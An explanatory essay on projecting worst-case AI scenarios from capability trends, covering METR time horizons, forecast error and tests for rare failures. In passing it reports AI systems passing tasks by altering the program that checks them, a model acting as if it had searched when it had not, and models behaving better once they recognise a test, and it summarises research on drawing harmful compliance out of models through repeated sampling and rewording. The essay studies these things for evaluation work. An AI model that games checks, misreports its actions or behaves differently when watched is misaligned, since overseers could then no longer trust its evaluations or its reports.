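# How worst-case scenarios for AI deployment are projected from technology trends

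## What is a worst-case scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A worst-case scenario describes the most harmful way something could turn out, within limits its author has set. Emergency planners write such scenarios for floods and epidemics, and insurers write them for hurricanes and terrorist attacks. Governments and research institutes have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). They usually start from what AI systems can do today, assume the recent rate of improvement continues for some years, and ask what could go wrong once millions of people use the improved systems. The resulting scenarios are seldom predictions, though readers often take them as such.

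### Forecasts, scenarios and worst cases

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range attached. In a large 2023 survey, for example, the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, reports this figure. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it.) We can check a forecaster's accuracy against events, at least over many forecasts. If a good forecaster gives many events a 20 percent chance, about one in five of them should happen.

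A scenario is a description of a course of events, with or without a probability, that people use to test plans. The standard definition is in the *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. The glossary defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

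*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an unusually clear example from American terrorism insurance. On an official form, insurers estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The form was part of the data collection for 2024, so the date had already passed and the scenario was not a forecast. The exercise is meant to measure each insurer's exposure, and for that purpose the exact street corner matters much more than the probability of an attack.

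Each event added to a scenario makes it less probable, because all its parts must come true together. If a scenario has five steps and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a one in 32 chance, or about 3 percent. Yet people tend to find the more detailed story more believable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper on how security officials use fiction and war games to think about AI, warn that vivid AI scenarios will seem more likely the more events they contain.

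A worst case is the most harmful outcome within a stated set of possibilities, so it is undefined until someone states the set. Suppose a family has to catch a noon flight, and the drive to the airport normally takes an hour. If they consider only ordinary traffic, the worst case is perhaps an hour and forty minutes, and they can leave early enough to cover it. If they also allow for a closed motorway, the worst case is a missed flight, and they may decide to travel the night before. If they allow for a fatal crash, the worst case is death. Each answer is correct for the possibilities considered. The family leaves the crash out when choosing a departure time, because no departure time would help, but considers it when checking the seat belts.

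Official planners also exclude highly unlikely extremes when they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk. This kind of exclusion is easier to overlook in scenarios about AI. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive work and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. Readers could mistake "Take-Off", the darkest of the five, for the government's worst case. The scenarios deliberately leave out any policy intervention by the British government so that officials can test policies against them, and the office does not estimate how likely each one is. For the first edition, in 2023, the office combined two extreme outcomes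 for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts then voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. Worse futures may therefore lie outside the set, as may milder ones that policy could bring about.

### Three states of knowledge

How informative a worst case is depends on what its author knows about the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Knight observed that a business that knows the probability of every outcome can plan with confidence without knowing how any single venture will end, because over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost. For example, if a shop's automated assistant handles a million conversations a year and promises a wrong refund in one of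 every 500, the shop can set aside money for about 2,000 wrong refunds.

Under Knightian uncertainty, people may know that a course of action could produce several bad outcomes, but know little or nothing about the probability of each. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes this in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and counts AI among the problems to which it may apply. For example, a bank that wants to let an AI system move customers' money can list bad outcomes. The system might pay the wrong account, be tricked by a criminal, or stop working on payday. But without records of similar systems, the bank has no data on how often each of these happens.

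A further kind of uncertainty arises when nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues follow the economists John Kay and Mervyn King in calling it radical uncertainty, and they explain it by a contrast with medicine. When a new drug may harm the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how it affects the patient, so the open question is how often a given dose causes it. There is no such catalogue of injuries for the most advanced AI systems. This is also a mathematical problem, because probabilities have to cover all the possible outcomes and add up to one. An analyst who thinks of five disasters and divides the whole probability of disaster among them has unknowingly given every other disaster a probability of zero.

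Carpenter and colleagues sort harmful events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves events out of the third group, which has to happen before anyone can try to estimate their odds. The boundaries between these groups can also shift for a whole field. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine needed more than a century of shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems before anyone could count the harms of drugs.

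Policy analysts often use the term "deep uncertainty" both when probabilities are unknown and when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) applies it to cases where nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence, including unprecedented events, such as an AI system escaping control, and very rare ones, such as global pandemics from new viruses. The Government Office for Science uses it where "even the range of possibilities" is unknown, and adds that more data will not resolve it. That last claim seems too strong as a general rule, given what happened in medicine, but it is a fair warning about decisions that people have to make by 2030.

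### From capability to social effect

Most worst-case scenarios for AI begin with something a system has done in a test and end with an effect on society. Sarma and colleagues divide the progression between the two into stages. *Capability* exists when at least one AI system can perform a given task, even if that system is probably still inside the company that built it. *Deployment* follows when companies build that ability into products and workflows that many people use. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable at scale.

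A hypothetical case shows why each stage needs its own evidence. Suppose a company sells an automated caller that phones people for shops and clinics to confirm appointments and chase unpaid bills. An analyst wants to know whether criminals could use it for mass fraud. The right evidence for capability is an experiment. Suppose researchers let the system call volunteers, and it persuades one in ten to transfer money. If criminals could place a million calls a day, multiplying the two figures would give 100,000 victims a day.

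The multiplication leaves out most of the steps between capability and harm. Whether criminals can place a million calls depends on the price of a call, how carefully the seller checks its customers and what telephone companies block, and the experiment measured none of these. Outside the laboratory, perhaps one person in ten picks up. People called at home have more reason for suspicion than volunteers in a study, so perhaps one in a thousand of those who pick up pays. The same million calls then produce 100 victims a day, a thousandth of the number in the first calculation, even though the capability is the same. To estimate the social effect, the analyst would need bank records, police reports and some idea of how people change their habits once they hear of the fraud. Such adaptation can greatly reduce the harm and is hard to foresee.

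The time between stages is just as hard to infer from earlier technologies. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to the economic histories that Sarma and colleagues cite. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first concerns productivity and the second counts users, which is evidence of deployment only. Still, software spreads over existing networks and doesn't require rewiring factories, so the earlier delays offer little reassurance. The distinction between stages also explains some disagreements among experts. An engineer who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In the survey that gave 2047 as the date when machines would be better than humans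 at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116.

Some harms can follow from a capability in very few steps. Mass fraud requires a large number of calls, but a single group with a dangerous virus could start an epidemic. Sarma and colleagues therefore consider a model that can help design such a virus a concern as soon as it exists, even before it goes on sale. They acknowledge that practical barriers affect how much the capability changes the danger, since a group with a design would still have to make the virus.

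### Why people project worst cases, and how they go wrong

Knight's averaging works because a business has many ventures, and gains on some cover losses on others. Nobody can average out a loss that rules out any further ventures. Nor can a society learn the true odds of an irreversible harm, such as a death or the collapse of an ecosystem, by suffering it a few times and adjusting. This is a reason to study outcomes that will probably never occur. The IPCC considers what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes because their consequences could be very large, while noting that they are not necessarily the most likely outcomes.

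The other reason is that preparation takes time. In 2001, American officials simulated a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. Montgomery and Nelson list the problems it exposed, including hospitals with no spare capacity for a surge of patients and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Nobody can add hospital capacity in the second week of an outbreak. Preparing for harm from AI is also slow, because skilled evaluators take years to train and computing centres take years to buy and build. If preparation starts only when the harm is visible, it may be too late for the slower measures.

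People who project worst cases can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Montgomery and Nelson trace each failure to a habit of thought. Analysts who think in probabilities rank outcomes by how likely and how harmful they are, and can be tempted to treat a small probability as zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the American aviation authority had warnings about aircraft as weapons but did not act on them because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Analysts who think in possibilities, a style that the sociologist Lee Clarke named, consider how bad an outcome would be and set aside its odds. In its extreme form, this style produced the "one percent doctrine", which required officials to treat a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real as a certainty. Montgomery and Nelson connect the doctrine with American alarm over weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, where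 inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. These two cases cannot show which failure is more common, and hindsight makes both look simpler than they were.

A false alarm can create a danger of its own. Nuclear planners who expected a surprise attack put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. The harm from a false alarm is also harder to see than the harm when a disaster strikes an unprepared country, because nobody can count the inventions that an unnecessary rule prevented. Sarma and colleagues, who set out both sides, observe that the prospect of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending if nothing limits the argument. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, goes further and calls a general policy of eliminating the worst of the worst cases a terrible idea, though he names conditions under which it makes sense.

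Anyone who projects a worst case for AI has to answer several questions. The analyst starts with measurements, asking how far a trend in capability will continue and what a test on a few thousand conversations can reveal about a system that holds billions. Where no measurement exists, the analyst needs a disciplined way to describe a disaster that has never happened, and then has to estimate its probability and the size of the loss. The next questions are how society will respond, which can make even the best estimate wrong, and how accurate earlier warnings turned out to be. A government or company needs to work through these questions before it can sensibly decide how bad a case to prepare for, what to do about it and when to start.

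## How far can a measured trend be extended?

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series beyond its last data point on the assumption that its pattern continues. Most projections of worst cases for AI begin this way, because AI systems improve quickly and analysts have several years of test scores. Researchers know a fair amount about how such extrapolations went wrong for older technologies, but much less about how they might go wrong for AI, where the best systems now pass nearly all the tests that produced the trend.

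### Fitting a curve

The analyst chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, extends the curve to a later date and states how far off the result could be. Suppose a town counts the households that own a heat pump and finds 100 two years ago, 200 last year and 400 this year. The count doubles every year, so the obvious curve is an exponential:

*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *y*₀ is the starting value, *t* is the time since the start, and *d* is the doubling time. With a starting value of 400 and a doubling time of one year, the curve reaches 12,800 after five years.

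The town may not have that many households. Growth that slows as it approaches a limit often follows a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S:

*y*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) / (1 + *E*(*t*)/*K*)

*E*(*t*) is the exponential curve and *K* is the ceiling. While *E*(*t*) is small compared with *K*, the denominator is close to one and the two curves almost coincide. The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential exactly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so the gap is less than 10 percent while the logistic curve is below 10 percent of the ceiling.

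With a ceiling of 4,000 households, the town's count this year would be 364 heat pumps instead of 400, and with a ceiling of 10,000 it would be 385. A slightly incomplete register could hide either difference. Five years later, the lower ceiling gives about 3,050 heat pumps, the higher one about 5,600 and the exponential 12,800. The town cannot work out the ceiling from early data, so it has to find it some other way, perhaps by counting the houses with room for a heat pump, but nobody has an equivalent count for AI.

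### How errors grew in past forecasts

Economists have tested extrapolation by forecasting from the figures available at some past date and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared several formulas, including a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as total production grows. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

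Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030. These ranges reflected typical errors, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

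Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and that the shocks accumulate. If an analyst estimates the trend from *m* past yearly changes and forecasts *h* years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

*h* + *h*²/*m*

The expected squared error of a forecast *h* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, is proportional to *h* + *h*²/*m*. The *h* term comes from unpredictable shocks. The *h*²/*m* term comes from getting the slope of the trend slightly wrong, which adds more error with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and beyond that the error from the slope is larger. With five past changes, the typical error of a ten-year forecast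 is five times that of a one-year forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simplest version implied, because unusually fast or slow progress in one year tended to continue into the next. In forecasts longer than about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend. These results are encouraging for such a simple method, but the sample makes it look more reliable than it would have been for a forecaster working in 1970. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies because costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, which the forecaster could not have known in advance. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

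There is little evidence that analysts can forecast better by extrapolating from a cause of progress, such as investment or production, than from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test of the same two laws, found that forecasts from production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time. When one forecast was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

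Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the less predictable it was. In their data, the price of milk fell by about 2 percent a year and stayed close to its trend. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, halving about every ten months, and was by far the most erratic. Every published doubling time for AI's performance on long software tasks is shorter than ten months. The comparison is loose, because a cost and a test result are different quantities, but by this comparison AI is improving faster than any technology on which anyone has tested the method.

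### The trend in AI time horizons

The most widely used trend for AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced systems. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A time horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of tasks the system can manage, and the system usually finishes them much faster than a human would.

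In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for the 50 percent time horizon, each based on a different period. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If that time horizon doubled every 88.6 days, one of METR's three figures, it would reach 12 × 2^(365/88.6), or about 209 hours, a year later. The other two doubling times give much lower results.

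| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time horizon one year after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 209 hours |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast by METR. The doubling times also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less, which makes the trends less steep. A chart on Poleg's website *Old/New*, which uses METR's fitted results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. At those rates, 12 hours would become 46 and 85 hours after a year, so the two longer trends have barely changed.

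In a one-year projection, the starting point adds more uncertainty than the slope. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, while the fastest doubling time gives a result only about five times as high as the slowest after one year. A better measurement of current AI would therefore improve a one-year forecast more than a better estimate of the doubling time would. Over two years, the slope adds more uncertainty, because the fastest doubling time gives a result 23 times as high as the slowest.

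A ceiling on time horizons would also change the projection. If the ceiling were 120 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would be at 10 percent of it, and the fastest trend would lead to about 79 hours after a year instead of 209. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because tiny differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away, since a logistic curve at this stage would look almost the same as an exponential.

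### Why worst-case analysts take the fast end

Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace old software that an automated attacker could break into. Its security staff believe the danger becomes serious when AI systems can do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from 12-hour tasks, the fastest of METR's trends reaches that level in about 11 months and the slowest in just over two years. If the hospital plans for the slow trend and the fast one continues, it is exposed for at least seven months. If it plans for the fast trend and is wrong, it replaces the software earlier than necessary, which costs money but is much easier to recover from.

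That reasoning justifies asking what would happen at the fast end, but it does not make the fast end likely. Projecting from the fast end assumes that the recent acceleration is real. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the 89-day figure, which is based on fewer models over a shorter period. The projection also assumes that whatever drove the recent growth, including larger budgets and new training methods, will continue at the same pace, and that growth will not reach a limit within the period. Combining the fast doubling time with the top of Cotra's interval gives about 1,150 hours after a year, but both would have to be true.

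Progress can also outpace the fastest trend on record. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, at a success rate of 80 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises a year's growth from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, so a worst case based on February's estimate would have been too optimistic within months. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

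Growth could speed up further if AI systems help to build their successors. In November 2026 METR published a study of this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on an internal index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69 days, and a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 470 hours in a year. Outsiders can do little to check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

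An analyst who bases a worst case on these trends should therefore state the range considered, such as "doubling times between 89 and 197 days, with no further acceleration", so readers can see that it excludes faster cases.

### Weak links in the measurements

A test stops measuring progress once the best systems pass nearly all of it. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's longest cyber task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. When a system solves every long task, its time horizon could be slightly longer than the longest task or many times longer. AISI could calculate a time horizon only because it limited how much text each system could process per task, which also makes the systems look less capable than they are.

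Longer tasks are expensive to create, and so is measuring how long humans take to complete them. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five, and relied on estimates for the rest. The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were largely the same. In the projection from 12 hours, that change alone raises the result after one year from 55 to 83 hours.

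Successive doublings of AI time horizons may also not be equal steps in difficulty, so an exponential trend may not show steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates time horizons of just under 4 minutes for early versions of GPT-4, so the trend since 2023 crosses this easier range, and some of its speed may come from the scale rather than from improvements in the systems.

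The measured trend also depends on how evaluators score cheating. An AI system sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that checks its answer. A system might attempt a long task ten times, solving it honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheats count as failures, 70 percent if they count as successes, and 57 percent if the evaluator discards them. Depending on the rule, the system's time horizon could be shorter or longer than this task. METR has people review and rescore suspicious attempts, but this corrects only the cheating that reviewers notice. Counting cheats as successes may even be informative for a worst-case projection, since analysts are partly worried about systems that break their instructions to reach a goal.

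The required success rate changes the level of the trend line much more than its slope. According to METR, the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. The success rate that matters depends on who is using the system. A hospital that wants to automate prescriptions needs a rate far above 80 percent, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure even a 99 percent success rate. A criminal can often try again, and ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But attempts are not fully independent. On tasks near its time horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, where retrying would have achieved nothing, and had mixed results on the rest.

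Companies also train their systems for the kind of work that tests reward. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks, or standard tests, often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that researchers have found test questions in the training data of many systems. Even without leaked questions, training favours some skills. Developers can reward a system automatically when its code runs or its proof is valid, but they have no program that can quickly check whether the system has chosen a good research question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which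 relays an account in MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. A trend measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to harms that would require this kind of judgement.

### From a point on the line to a harm

The hospital's staff decided that month-long tasks were dangerous, but METR's chart does not show this. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to which harm. To connect the two, an analyst needs a risk model, which is an explicit chain of causes from a hazard to a harm, with estimates for each link. Extrapolating the trend provides an estimate for at most one link.

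AISI's tests of AI cyberattacks leave out much of what a real attack requires. Besides its short tasks, AISI uses simulated company networks in which an AI system has to carry out a long attack. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts. It also completed another, which no system had solved before, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the system already had access when it began. A real attacker would have to get in and avoid the people watching for intruders. AISI says its trend does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how well it would do against defended systems.

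Extending the trend can also lead forecasters to expect serious harm later than it occurs. Criminals might divide a month-long job into short tasks that current systems can already do, with a person making the difficult decisions in between. Serious harm could then occur long before any system had a time horizon of a month. But a defender with access to the same systems might find and fix the weakness first, so harm could also stay level while time horizons kept growing.

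AI can complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI tracks how often its AI agents complete research tasks inside the company, and Google has published similar figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, calculates from these data that AI has an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might finish the same task in a tenth of the time, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

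Real work is also difficult to measure. METR's progress report of February 2026 describes a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. Success rates also vary with the type of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

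### Whether several trends can check one another

Defenders of extrapolation reply that their argument doesn't depend on any single test. If separate groups use different tasks and find similar growth, a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain the result. The doubling times do agree fairly well. AISI estimated 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. When AISI fitted METR's software results at the same success rate, it found 4.2 months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine learning tasks, reports 4.8 months.

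Estimates of the time horizons themselves agree much less than estimates of their doubling time. The WeirdML tasks give Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzes METR's data and shows the same contrast. Allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in those human times could make every time horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because it would affect all models equally.

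The agreement on slopes is good evidence that performance on checkable computer tasks has been doubling every four or five months. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because the tests are less independent than they seem. They cover many of the same models, made by the same few companies with similar training methods. If those methods stop working, all the trends will probably slow together, much as forecasts based on time and those based on production tended to fail together for older technologies.

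The disagreement over levels matters more if the gap between tests and real work is widening than if it stays constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 4.2 months each, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 21 months, which is a short delay for anyone preparing for a disaster. If the gap is widening, the delay could be much longer. Naam's site presents evidence that it is widening. At 80 percent success, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends implied.

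OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At that level of reliability, the length of task the agents could manage had more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started to give them easier work. The slow growth at 80 percent success can give some comfort to a business that needs dependable results, but the faster growth at lower rates matters more to someone preparing for attackers who need to succeed only once.

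## How can a small test show the worst a widely used system will do?

A trend in test scores doesn't show failures too rare to occur in the tests. Developers usually test an AI system on hundreds or thousands of questions and then release it to people who ask it billions, so a failure that nobody saw in testing can happen every day. Evaluators try to account for these rare failures by running larger tests and extrapolating from near misses. When they worry more about deliberate misuse than accidents, they also try to make the system as dangerous as they can and see how dangerous it becomes.

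### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a pharmacy chain asks its automated assistant 1,000 questions about medicines and gets no dangerous answers. If dangerous answers occur at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting none is

(1 − *p*)^1000

The chance of seeing no dangerous answers falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. If the rate were higher, more than 95 percent of such tests would have turned up at least one. The chain can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent, but it can't claim a much lower rate. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials give an upper bound of about 3/*n*.

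A rate of 0.3 percent would produce 3 million dangerous answers over a billion questions. The true number could be zero, because 0.3 percent is only the highest rate the test cannot rule out. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, the chain would need to run about 3 million clean trials and check every answer.

The same arithmetic shows when a rare failure is likely to appear. If a system fails once in a million uses on average, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. After 3 million uses it is about 95 percent, and after 10 million a failure is almost certain. For a harm that must not happen even once, the chance of a first failure matters more than the average number of failures.

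Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand versions of one question about paracetamol are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Questions written by the chain's staff may also omit what customers ask when they are drunk, confused or lying.

### Larger tests with real conversations

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove its last answer and have the new model write another. An AI grader then checks the new answers for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and they can later compare the forecast with what happened.

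Reusing conversations also makes the test harder to recognise, and a model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked an AI system to pick out tests, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to only about 5 percent of real conversations and almost the same share of replayed ones.

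OpenAI's summary of this work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, but a few forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

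For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. But it gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer worried about a new model mostly wants to know what has changed, so this is an advantage, though 11 cases is a small sample.

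Even a test of this size misses the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Rare answers to the same question

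Most tests ask each question once, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74 percent. For the most resistant of the five models tested, the rate rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

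Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an established statistical technique for estimating rare events, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten, and the original would give it one time in 100,000. Each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the average over many samples is the correct one in 100,000. The technique requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack.

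Angell and colleagues then had another AI system reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from 0.02 percent to 45 percent with the most effective of 25 rewordings. Even a precise estimate for one wording therefore shows little about how the model will respond when millions of people ask for the same thing in their own words. To estimate the risk across all those users, evaluators need to know how it varies between queries.

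### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to forecast failures that never occurred in a test. The method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. If a model refuses 100 dangerous requests, an ordinary test records 100 identical successes. The elicitation probabilities might show that the model would almost never comply with 99 of them, but would comply with the other once in 500 attempts.

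From these probabilities, Jones and colleagues calculate several measures of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment, roughly the success rate of the best attack anyone happens to try. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

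Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.01 percent, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces it, is 63 percent.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

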